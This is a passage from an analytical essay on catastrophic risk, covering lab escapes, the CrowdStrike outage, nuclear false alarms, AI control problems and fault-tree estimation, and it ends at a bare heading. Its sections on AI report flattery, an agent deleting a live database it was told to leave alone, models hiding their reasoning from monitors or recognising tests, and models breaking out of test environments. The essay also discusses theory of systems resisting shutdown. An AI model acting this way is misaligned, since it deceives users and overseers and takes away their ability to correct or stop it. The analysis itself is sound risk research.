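Stuart Blacksell and colleagues reviewed public reports of laboratory accidents between 2000 and 2021. They found 309 infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 pathogen escapes. About half of the infections involved a single type of salmonella, mostly in outbreaks that American investigators had traced to teaching and clinical laboratories. The infection count therefore depends heavily on who investigates. The reviewers acknowledged this bias and called for a formal worldwide reporting system.

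American laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens must report any theft, loss or release. Between 2004 and 2010 they filed 727 reports, about 100 a year, including 11 infections. Most of these incidents harmed nobody, so they are not comparable with the 16 escapes. But they suggest that a search of journals and newspapers misses most of the smaller failures that laboratories could learn from.

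A count of escapes also doesn't show how many people each one infected. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and live Brucella bacteria escaped in its waste gas. More than 10,000 people later tested positive, but brucellosis rarely passes from person to person. SARS escaped from a Beijing laboratory in 2004 and did spread between people, but health officials contained it after nine cases.

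The nearest precedent for a global disaster is the influenza of 1977, which spread worldwide. It closely resembled strains from around 1950, which suggests that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

### One update, millions of computers

Shared software can cause the same error on many computers without the error passing from one to another. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update, containing new rules for recognising attacks, to Windows computers that used its Falcon program. One part of the software expected 21 values for each rule, but another supplied only 20. The mismatch had been harmless because earlier rules accepted any value in the last place. The new rules made the program read the missing value, so it read beyond the memory it was allowed to use and crashed the computer.

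CrowdStrike's automatic checker also had a bug, so it passed the update. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate 8.5 million machines had crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

The CrowdStrike failure came from an interaction of parts, and tight coupling made it much worse. The company had released the rules to everyone at once. Releasing them to a small group first would have exposed the same mistake with a small fraction of the damage, and CrowdStrike later adopted staged releases. Fewer than 1% of Windows machines crashed, which is far from a global catastrophe, but the case shows that backups offer little protection when they run the same software as the machines they replace.

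### What near misses are evidence of

A near miss is evidence that things go wrong more often than expected, but also that the safeguards work. Whether it raises or lowers an analyst's estimate of the risk depends on what the analyst already believed.

Suppose an analyst expects one serious false alarm every ten years, and thinks it equally likely that one in ten such alarms would lead to war or that one in 1,000 would. (These starting beliefs are invented.) Hart and Goldwater list four alarms in 1979 and 1980 that were serious enough to bring in senior officers, and none led to war. The probability of the one-in-ten view drops only from 50% to 40%, because that view also implied that most alarms would not lead to war. The average chance of war per alarm falls from about 5% to 4%, but alarms are 20 times as frequent as the analyst had thought, so the estimated risk of war rises about sixteenfold.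 An analyst who already knew how often alarms happened would learn only that none of them led to war, and would lower the estimate.

This treats all alarms alike, but some come much closer to disaster than others. A better measure is how many independent safeguards were left. NORAD evaluated 147 possible threats to North America in 1979 and the first half of 1980, and none reached the final stage, a conference with the president, so several safeguards remained. But Sagan warned that they could fail together, for instance if a false alarm coincided with a Soviet missile test. On 15 March 1980, a Soviet submarine exercise triggered one of the four serious alarms. If the chip had failed that day instead of eleven weeks later, the sensors would have shown real launches during the false alarm.

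Human judgement is not always a safeguard either. Twenty-five days before Petrov's alarm, Soviet officers had to interpret an ambiguous radar track, and a pilot following their orders shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard.

Survivorship also complicates the inference, because nobody would be here to count a false alarm that had killed everyone. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that this "anthropic shadow" leads people to underestimate the probability of such disasters. The philosopher Teruji Thomas has since argued that it creates no such bias. The dispute matters less for nuclear war, because even the worst famine estimates leave about a billion people alive, who would know that a war had happened. The decades without one are therefore evidence about the risk, though only weak evidence about rare events.

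Secrecy is probably a bigger problem. Petrov's alarm became public only in the 1990s, and before June 1980 NORAD kept no record of random equipment errors, which its staff thought occurred two or three times a year. Counts of near misses can therefore be too low. On the other hand, dramatic incidents such as the Norwegian rocket are often retold, which can make them sound worse than they were. Turning counts of near misses into a probability of war requires a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause a war.

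### AI failures and proofs about software

Errors in deployed AI systems have followed similar patterns. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. According to the company, several training changes that had each looked beneficial may together have caused the problem. Its standard tests had shown nothing wrong, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

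In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to make no changes. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, much as NORAD had done after 1979. Neither case came close to a catastrophe, but they are relevant because companies are giving similar systems more important work.

AI can also remove some errors. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Tests check only the inputs someone tries, while a machine-checked proof covers every input within stated limits. Such proofs used to take experts years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) describes the cost as too high for almost everyone until now.

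According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover only 239 entry points to the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of one type of processor and operating system. They show that the programs will not crash or misuse memory within those limits, but not that the programs give useful or correct answers.

Errors can also lie in the software that a verified program relies on. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of a file-compression program that had been verified in the language Lean. The test exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that the program needs to run.

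A proof that covered every possible rules file could have prevented the CrowdStrike crash, because it would have ruled out reading outside permitted memory. A proof would not have prevented the Soviet alarm of 1983 if the specification treated any sufficiently bright infrared source as a missile. It would not have helped at Bikini either, because a program could have solved the designers' equations perfectly and still left out lithium-7.

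### Where the class ends

A harm belongs in this class if it would have been avoided had the system done what its designers intended. "Intended" should refer to their purpose, not to the written specification. Otherwise, the 1983 alarm could fall outside the class, since the satellite may have followed its specification exactly. The alarm was a technical error because the designers wanted the satellite to report missiles, and it reported sunlight as missiles.

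A technical error must go against a purpose that the designers actually had. If the general wish to avoid nuclear war counted, every accidental step towards one would be a technical error. In 1980, a faulty chip caused a false warning, and bomber crews started their engines. The fault in the chip was a technical error, but the crews' response was not, because they were following a procedure designed to produce that response to a warning.

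The Korean airliner case also needs more than one label. The plane entered Soviet airspace only because of a technical error, a mistake with the autopilot that took it off course. But the fighter that shot it down worked as designed and its pilot followed orders, so more reliable equipment would not have prevented the shooting. The missiles in the false-alarm war, which nobody can recall, also work as built.

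## Control problems: systems that their operators cannot steer or stop

The leaders in the false-alarm war discover their mistake but cannot call the missiles back. Control over a system takes three abilities, and here only the third is missing:

- setting the system's aims
- noticing when it is going wrong
- correcting or stopping it

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires people to sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. The paper also stresses that whether something is under control depends on whose control is in question, and at what level. For example, a general may control an army that the elected government no longer controls.

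Under their definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, as when fake AI-written submissions overwhelm a research journal. The definition is useful for studying how AI affects institutions, but it is too broad for classifying catastrophes. The class of control problems here covers only powerful systems with one or more operators.

### From Wiener to Russell

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) discussed draughts programs that could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He warned that a fast machine might finish its task long before anyone understood what it was doing.

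Wiener distinguished a lack of power from a lack of information. A patient with locomotor ataxia has healthy muscles but cannot stand, because he cannot feel where his limbs are. Likewise, an operator with a working off switch may not know until too late that he should use it. Wiener imagined a factory set to make as many bottles as possible, whose owner goes bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

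He also worried that a machine might be given the wrong aims. Nobody could train a machine for nuclear war on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules of the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing the country's survival.

Bostrom popularised the term "control problem" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) identifies two theses behind arguments like Bostrom's. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, very different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips kills everyone, partly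 because people might switch it off.

In a similar story, which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig attribute to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers that can prove the Riemann hypothesis. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an unreleased version of Claude has since produced a proof without taking over the Earth's resources. If the report is right, a hard goal does not always call for extreme measures. The argument for expecting such measures is stronger for goals with no natural end, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

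Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) proposed that machines should start out uncertain about what people want. In 2017, he and three colleagues had shown why this might help with a simple model called the off-switch game. Suppose a machine's plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its users and a 40% chance of costing them 10. Going ahead is worth 2 points on average. If the machine instead waits for a person who knows which case applies and can switch it off, the average rises to 6, because that person blocks the plan only when it is bad. A machine that maximises the users' expected benefit would therefore not disable the switch.

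The result depends on how reliable the person is. If they make the wrong decision a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which falls below 2 once e exceeds 40%. A machine that was certain of its plan would have no reason to wait. This deference is therefore weakest when a system is very confident or has much better judgement than its overseers. Wiener had made a similar point about slavery, writing that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together."

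### Always and never

Military planners faced a control problem long before AI developers did. Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and must never go off otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because many precautions against one failure make the other more likely.

Suppose, for illustration, that each officer has a 1% chance of failing to carry out a genuine order and a 1% chance of launching without one. If two officers must both act, they miss about 2% of genuine orders but launch wrongly only 0.01% of the time. If either can act alone, the figures swap. Requiring any two out of three officers reduces both to about 0.03%, so the dilemma can be eased. But this assumes the officers fail independently, which they may not do if all three rely on the same faulty screen.

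Governments have differed in how they balance being able to use nuclear weapons when needed against preventing unauthorised use. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some American commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. From the 1960s, coded locks on American weapons made unauthorised use harder. British submarine crews can still fire their missiles without a code from ashore.

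Missiles launched on a false alarm cannot be recalled because governments have mostly given priority to ensuring that their weapons always work when ordered. The United States fits self-destruct devices to missiles that it launches in tests, so the technology for stopping a mistaken launch exists, but it chooses not to fit them to missiles on alert. One worry is that an enemy who obtained the codes could destroy the missiles in flight.

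### Activities that nobody is placed to halt

Sometimes each participant can stop its own part of an activity but nobody can stop the whole. Wiener thought science was partly like this. It develops so slowly compared with a human life that an individual scientist sees only a small part of the process and can only partly judge where it is heading.

The AI industry moves quickly, but a single company has little control over its direction. In early 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude in a dispute with Anthropic over safety limits. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that a researcher who resigned from Anthropic believes companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. Anthropic has written that without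 global coordination, companies and governments will have to make hard safety decisions under competitive pressure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*.

Saying that "nobody can stop this" is convenient for companies that want to continue, and it may be true only because nobody has yet built the means to stop it. A company can slow down alone, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it delayed a model called Astra. Governments have also halted collective activities before. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although no single country could have solved the problem.

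### A narrower test

The basic test for this class is whether those responsible would have prevented the next event if they had been able to steer, correct or stop the system. With hindsight, the answer is almost always yes. Officials would have stopped the virus, and astronomers would have steered the asteroid away. The label is therefore useless if lost control includes any power that people wish they had, because it would then cover nearly every disaster.

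A link should go in this class only if it meets four conditions:

1. The analyst can name the system and the people who were running it.
2. Those people lacked one of the three abilities, although they could realistically have built it in or kept it, and an observer could have discovered this before anything went wrong.
3. They would have used the ability, because they did not want what the system was doing or was about to do.
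4. Giving them that ability and changing nothing else would have prevented the next event.

An asteroid does not meet the first condition because nobody operates it. A deliberate nuclear attack does not meet the third because the government intends its missiles to arrive. The mistaken launch meets all four conditions. One link in the chain of events behind the Iberian blackout also meets them, because the operators could not switch on their spare equipment fast enough, a delay that an inspector could have measured on any ordinary day.

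The second condition matters most because it lets people check for a control problem before a disaster, rather than only identify one afterwards. Operators can run a drill to see whether they can stop the system. If they lose that ability only because the disaster destroys it, as when a war kills the engineers who run a power station, the link is classified under whatever caused the destruction.

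For collective activities, the third condition distinguishes control problems from conflicts over aims, which look similar. Participants have a control problem if they would all stop provided the others did, but have no way to agree to stop and check that everyone has. If some would continue anyway, they have a conflict over aims, which better coordination would not settle.

### Sudden loss of control to an AI system

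The strongest argument for a sudden loss of control rests on the possibility that a system's aims match its developers' only in situations like those in training. It doesn't require the system to be malicious or conscious. Developers cannot simply write aims into a system, so they shape it by rewarding results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review published in February, describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

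That mistake was harmless and easy to see. A far more capable system with the wrong aims might recognise when it was being tested and behave well until people depended on it. Developers would then see good results whether or not its aims were right, and the first clear evidence of a problem might come when they could no longer correct it.

Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis, because a single abrupt event decides humanity's fate. The disruption starts with one superintelligent system and spreads through the networks that connect finance, factories and power grids. Each computer the system acquires helps it acquire more and makes outside intervention harder. In nature something usually limits such growth, as when predators run short of prey, but nothing comparable limits it here. Under the five classes, the scenario starts as a technical error and becomes a control problem through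 a feedback loop.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for a loss of control scenario. A system must be able to undermine control, it must tend to use that ability harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has the access to do so. Evidence for one condition is not evidence for the other two, which is partly why experts disagree widely. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never become capable enough or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

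### Slow loss through many small changes

People might also lose control without any AI system seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well. This is partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Less obviously, it is also because these institutions cannot function without people. Workers earn about 60% of US national output and consumers spend about 70% of it, so businesses depend on people both to make things and to buy them.

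If AI does most of the work, states will depend less on their citizens. A state that taxes AI companies instead of workers has less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that rely on oil revenue, whose governments can be less responsive to their citizens. Even a dictator needs soldiers who will follow orders, but automated security forces could remove that limit.

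The obvious remedies may only replace one problem with another. If the state shares out the wealth that AI produces, people will have an income but will depend on a state that no longer needs them. Companies, armies and artists that refuse to hand work to AI may lose out to rivals that use it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say over where the economy goes. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, land or energy because AI-run businesses can pay more for the same resources. Even the first could be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent, and the second could end in extinction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a shorter route to the second outcome, in which people lose their jobs and can no longer afford basic needs. Safeguards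 against this route would have to protect people's livelihoods as well as govern how AI spreads.

All three abilities erode here. Markets and governments take fewer of their aims from people, economic growth hides the change, and votes and strikes lose their force. But each step might have willing customers, so the early stages fail the third condition of the narrower test. The process becomes a control problem when people want to reverse it and find that they cannot. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking its progress with measures such as AI's share of national output and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. These would help people detect the loss of control before it was complete.

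### One accumulative scenario, link by link

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis also describes a gradual process, but one that ends abruptly. Small disruptions from many AI systems weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse. She calls her illustration, set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER", after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and loss of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement.

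| Link | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants manipulate people, who become easier to manipulate again | Feedback loop | Each success prepares the next. |
| Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids | Technical error | The makers meant the devices to keep intruders out. |
| Governments watch citizens, citizens resist, and governments watch them more | Feedback loop | The response strengthens its own cause. |
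| Automation removes nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and a basic income falls short | Control problem or none | The answer depends on whether governments wanted to fund it and could not. |
| Trading systems react to one another and destabilise markets | Feedback loop | Each reaction sets off others. |
| A cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents, and markets crash | None | So large an attack would badly damage a healthy society too. |
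| Blackouts and distrust together prevent a recovery | Lethal combination | Society might survive either one alone. |
| Minor faults in AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications | Technical error and small trigger | The same faults did little harm in calmer times. |
| Countries in crisis cannot help each other, and regional wars spread | Feedback loop | Each country's troubles worsen its neighbours'. |

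All five classes appear in this scenario, but only one link might be a control problem. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* nevertheless treats accumulative risk as a kind of gradual loss of control. That label fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument much better than it fits this scenario, where most of the damage comes from feedback loops that no one dampens in time.

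The table also shows some weaknesses in the story. Under Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, a modest trigger can bring down a weakened world, but her example uses a coordinated attack on three continents. She includes terrorists who use AI to design pathogens, yet the final sequence works without them. None of the feedback loops has an estimated strength or a limit, so nobody can yet tell which would pass the test for that class. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need to build and validate models of how such loops interact.

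She also answers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, arguing that the modern world is far more connected and that COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere within months. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because most economies recovered.

### The case for doubt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world the way electricity and the internet did. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products on it, and the adoption of those products across society. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan lists language models as an invention, AI code editors as an innovation, and people making simple apps as early adoption. Adoption takes longest because organisations have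 to change how they work, and it is slowest where mistakes could kill people.

On control, they mainly argue that capability is not the same as power. A system can endanger the world only if it gets access to money, machines or weapons, and people can limit that access, audit what the system does and install circuit breakers. A system that took orders as literally as the paperclip maximiser would fail at minor jobs long before anyone gave it a major one. dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, traces the central disagreement to the essay's diagram of two causal chains from greater capability to loss of control.

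dkalish replies by pointing to the "AI 2027" scenario, in which competition leads the United States and China to create special economic zones that remove many of the obstacles to rapid adoption. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Slow adoption also offers little protection inside AI companies, which adopt their own products first. At Anthropic, for example, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code by May 2026.

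Events since the essay appeared have weakened its assumption that people decide how much access a system gets. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to another Fortune article (2026). The essay's practical advice still holds, since tighter permissions and better monitoring are sensible precautions on either view.

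Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse. Jedlička argues that people who saw their influence shrinking would organise, protest and change the law, and that fear of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrived. The paper cites the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that somebody still has to decide to walk through.

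Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would make resistance harder, though it could still succeed. Jedlička's argument does not establish that it would, because opposition can lose or lead to a conflict that is itself dangerous. The gradual argument is therefore better as an account of pressures that people will have to resist than as a forecast.

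### The three abilities in late 2026

In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the capabilities relevant to a loss of control, but not at levels that would enable one. Agents still failed at long tasks, and models had copied themselves to new servers only in the laboratory. Some of this is now out of date, since agents can handle much longer tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from August, still describes the evidence as being about component capabilities rather than the ability to cause a full loss of control.

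Developers can influence the aims of their systems but cannot yet set them reliably. The researcher who left Anthropic said that the field has only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out the company's intended values and generally puts safety first, which includes not undermining appropriate human oversight. The stated reason is that current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it. The oversight requirement is stronger than the deference in Russell's model, because it is meant to hold even when the AI is confident. Including it in the constitution does not ensure that training instils it.

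Operators' ability to notice problems is most at risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less informative. Monitors also rely on the reasoning that models write out before acting, but according to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or give a misleading "cover story".

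Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believe that the strongest unreleased models can be released safely, and that these models have proved difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want companies to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous and outsiders cannot examine the models, but these are the people closest to the evidence, and the public incidents are consistent with their account. For example, the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

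Developers have kept at least some ability to stop their systems. After the summer's break-outs, both companies paused some of their evaluations and added monitoring. OpenAI slowed Astra's release because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, while Anthropic said that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its August risk report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By the narrower test, the break-outs were control problems within a single experiment, to the extent that staff noticed too late to intervene, but not for the company as a whole, which could still end the experiment.

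Holding back a release leaves much of the risk in place. Anthropic had no plans to release a model it called "Model 2", but its staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A company spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Such a model would become harder to switch off as more of the company's work came to depend on it.

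## Putting probabilities on classified scenarios

A list of the links in a scenario is a good start for estimating how likely the scenario is, though classifying the links is not enough to establish this. Engineers turn such lists into probabilities with two kinds of diagram. A fault tree works back from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and an event tree works forward from one event to what might follow.

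### A small tree solved in numbers

Fault trees have two basic kinds of gate. Under an AND gate, every event must happen for the failure to occur. Under an OR gate, one is enough. If events A and B are independent, the probabilities are:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

Suppose the mistaken report in the false-alarm war can come from a sensor fault, with an invented chance of 10% a year, or from a misread military exercise, with an invented chance of 5%. The OR gate gives the yearly chance of a mistaken report as 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5%. A launch also requires staff to miss the mistake (2%, also invented) and leaders to decide to fire (10%, also invented). The AND gate gives the yearly chance of a launch as 14.5% × 2% × 10%, or 0.029%, about one in 3,400.

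Perfect sensors would cut this risk by only about two thirds, because exercises could still cause a false report. Halving the chance that staff miss the mistake would halve the risk, whatever caused the false report.

An event tree can then start from the mistaken launch. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the war grows to full scale, and a 40% chance that a full-scale war produces enough soot for a collapse:

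| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The war stops early | 100% − 80% | 20% |
| Full-scale war without a collapse | 80% × 60% | 48% |
| Full-scale war and a collapse | 80% × 40% | 32% |

Analysts can feed the result of a fault tree into an event tree, as the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) explains. Here the yearly chance of a collapse is 0.029% × 32%, or about one in 11,000. Multiplying the three probabilities for the layers of defence gives the probability of one path through such a tree.

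Feedback loops are hard to represent in either diagram because a branch cannot lead back to its own starting point. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) explains how to cut a loop so that analysts can solve the tree. Analysts then have to estimate the loop's effect separately.

### How likely is a nuclear war by mistake?

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built a fault tree for a nuclear war between the United States and Russia started by a false alarm. They modelled both countries as following the American procedure, which has three stages. Staff first examine the alarm. If a second type of sensor seems to confirm it, they hold a threat assessment conference. The president joins only at the last stage, to decide whether to launch.

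The tree has one branch for calm periods and one for crises, joined by an OR gate. In a calm period, an alarm must pass through all three stages. In a crisis, a first-stage alarm can be enough if staff cannot explain it before time runs out. The model also includes a terrorist nuclear explosion that looks like an attack by the other country, but this adds little to the total probability.

The main inputs, some of which Barrett and colleagues give in an online appendix, vary greatly in quality:

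| Input | Evidence | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage alarms | American records for 1977–83 | 43 to 255 a year |
| Threat assessment conferences | The same records | None or two a year |
| Crises | The Cuban missile crisis and a few doubtful cases | Most likely one in 50 years, each lasting 13–30 days |
| Chance that a leader launches in a calm period | One case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995 | 0–100%, with an average of 33% |
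| Chance that a leader launches in a crisis | No cases | 0–100%, with an average of 50% |

A computer drew 10,000 sets of inputs from these ranges. The average result was a 2% chance of war a year, but the median was 0.9% because a few very high results pulled up the average. The middle 90% of results ran from 0.02% to 7%, a factor of 350.

The results depend especially heavily on whether leaders would ever believe a false alarm in a calm period. If they never would, the average falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%, with a range of 0.001% to 5%. Other important inputs are how long leaders have to decide, how many alarms reach the second stage, and how likely leaders are to launch.

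The launch figures are the weakest. They come from a statistical rule that starts by treating every probability as equally likely, then lowers the average each time a leader faces an alarm and does not fire. If Podvig is right to doubt that the 1995 alarm reached Yeltsin, the calm-period input loses its only case and its average rises from 33% to 50%. Evidence that the incident was less dangerous than believed would raise the model's estimate of the chance of a launch in calm periods.

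The absence of a war helps to rule out only the highest figures. If the risk were 7% a year, the chance of getting through the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 without such a war would be about 7%. At 2% a year it would be 47%, and at 0.02% it would be 99%. A period without war is therefore only about twice as likely at 0.02% as at 2%.

The alarm records were 30 years old when the paper came out, because NORAD stopped releasing them in the 1980s. Barrett and colleagues think that some of their inputs are too high, but that the model also omits many ways a war could start. They advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to any single value.

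### A wider tree without probabilities

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, extended the approach to 14 scenarios. Six involve an intentional first strike, which may follow the deliberate or unintended escalation of a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis. In the other eight, a state wrongly believes that another state has attacked it with nuclear weapons. Four of those begin with a real nuclear explosion, such as an accident or a terrorist bomb, and four with a false alarm.

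They also collected 60 historical incidents but did not calculate a probability of war. To do so, they would have had to judge how close each incident came to war, which historians disagree about. They thought any estimate would involve considerable guesswork and probably be badly wrong.

An earlier calculation by Martin Hellman, which they use as an illustration, shows the difficulty. Hellman multiplied four numbers:

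- 0.06 events a year that could start a crisis like the one over Cuba
- a 33% chance that such an event becomes a crisis
- a 10–50% chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon
- a 10–50% chance that this leads to full-scale war

The result is between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. The whole 25-fold spread comes from the last two steps, which have never happened. Baum and colleagues suggest that the estimates for the first two steps should have been ranges as well, since they rest on only three events.

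### Why class totals do not add up

A risk register might give a probability for each scenario and list every class that appears in it. Here is a small one with invented numbers:

| Scenario | Yearly probability | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| A false alarm starts a nuclear war | 0.03% | Technical error, small trigger, control problem, feedback loop |
| A border clash grows into a nuclear war | 0.05% | Small trigger, feedback loop |
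| A pathogen escapes from a laboratory | 0.02% | Technical error, feedback loop |

The class totals are 0.10% for feedback loops, 0.08% for small triggers, 0.05% for technical errors and 0.03% for control problems. These add up to 0.26%, but the probabilities of the three scenarios add up to only 0.10%, because adding the class totals counts the false-alarm war four times and each of the other two scenarios twice.

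The correction is to add up scenarios, not classes. Each class total is still useful on its own, for example to show that technical errors play a part in half of the total risk. If a register needs class totals that add up, each scenario should count only towards its main class.

Adding the probabilities of scenarios can also give the wrong total if the scenarios share a cause. The Cuban missile crisis appears under several of Baum and colleagues' scenarios, because it could have led to a deliberate strike and also produced false alarms. Suppose a crisis occurs in 2% of years, and during a crisis each of three routes has a 50% chance of leading to war. Each route then has a yearly probability of 1%, so adding them gives 3%, which is more than the 2% chance of a crisis. If the routes are independent once a crisis has begun, the correct figure is 2% × (1 − 0.5³), or 1.75%.

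Ignoring a shared cause makes the total probability too high under an OR gate and too low under an AND gate, where the error is often much larger. If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time, and half of each one's failures come from a single shared cause, such as a power cut, both fail about 0.5% of the time, which is 50 times as often as if they were independent.

Barrett and colleagues cite the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair's example of NORAD, which in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions. Any two of the three could justify high confidence that an attack was under way. A crisis would make a launch more likely and also remove a safeguard, because the intelligence might already point to war and one faulty sensor could then be enough for high confidence.

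Losing control of an AI system is also an AND gate, since it requires capability, a harmful tendency and access together. Multiplying separate estimates of their probabilities would understate the risk if companies give the most access to their most capable systems.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a carefully built tree can rest on a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

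P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the risk is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to the total risk. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

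A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They recommend checking the theory, the model and the calculations separately. The Castle Bravo designers' mistake about lithium-7 was in the model. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 to a calculation error, in which one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

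The correction matters most for tiny probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, below 10⁻⁴⁰, but nobody can be that sure of an argument. For a risk of 2% a year, a one in a thousand chance of a flaw in the argument usually makes little difference.

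For moderate probabilities, a mistake could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower, but a risk of one in a billion has very little room to fall. A stronger objection to the result is that it depends on the risk if the argument fails, which is the hardest number to estimate. A flaw in a proof of safety is not itself evidence of danger, so that risk could still be small. If it were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would be only two in a billion.

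If there are two independent arguments, each with a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the original numbers, the total falls to about two in a billion. But two arguments that rely on the same physical theory could both fail if the theory is wrong.

### Two attempts to model interactions

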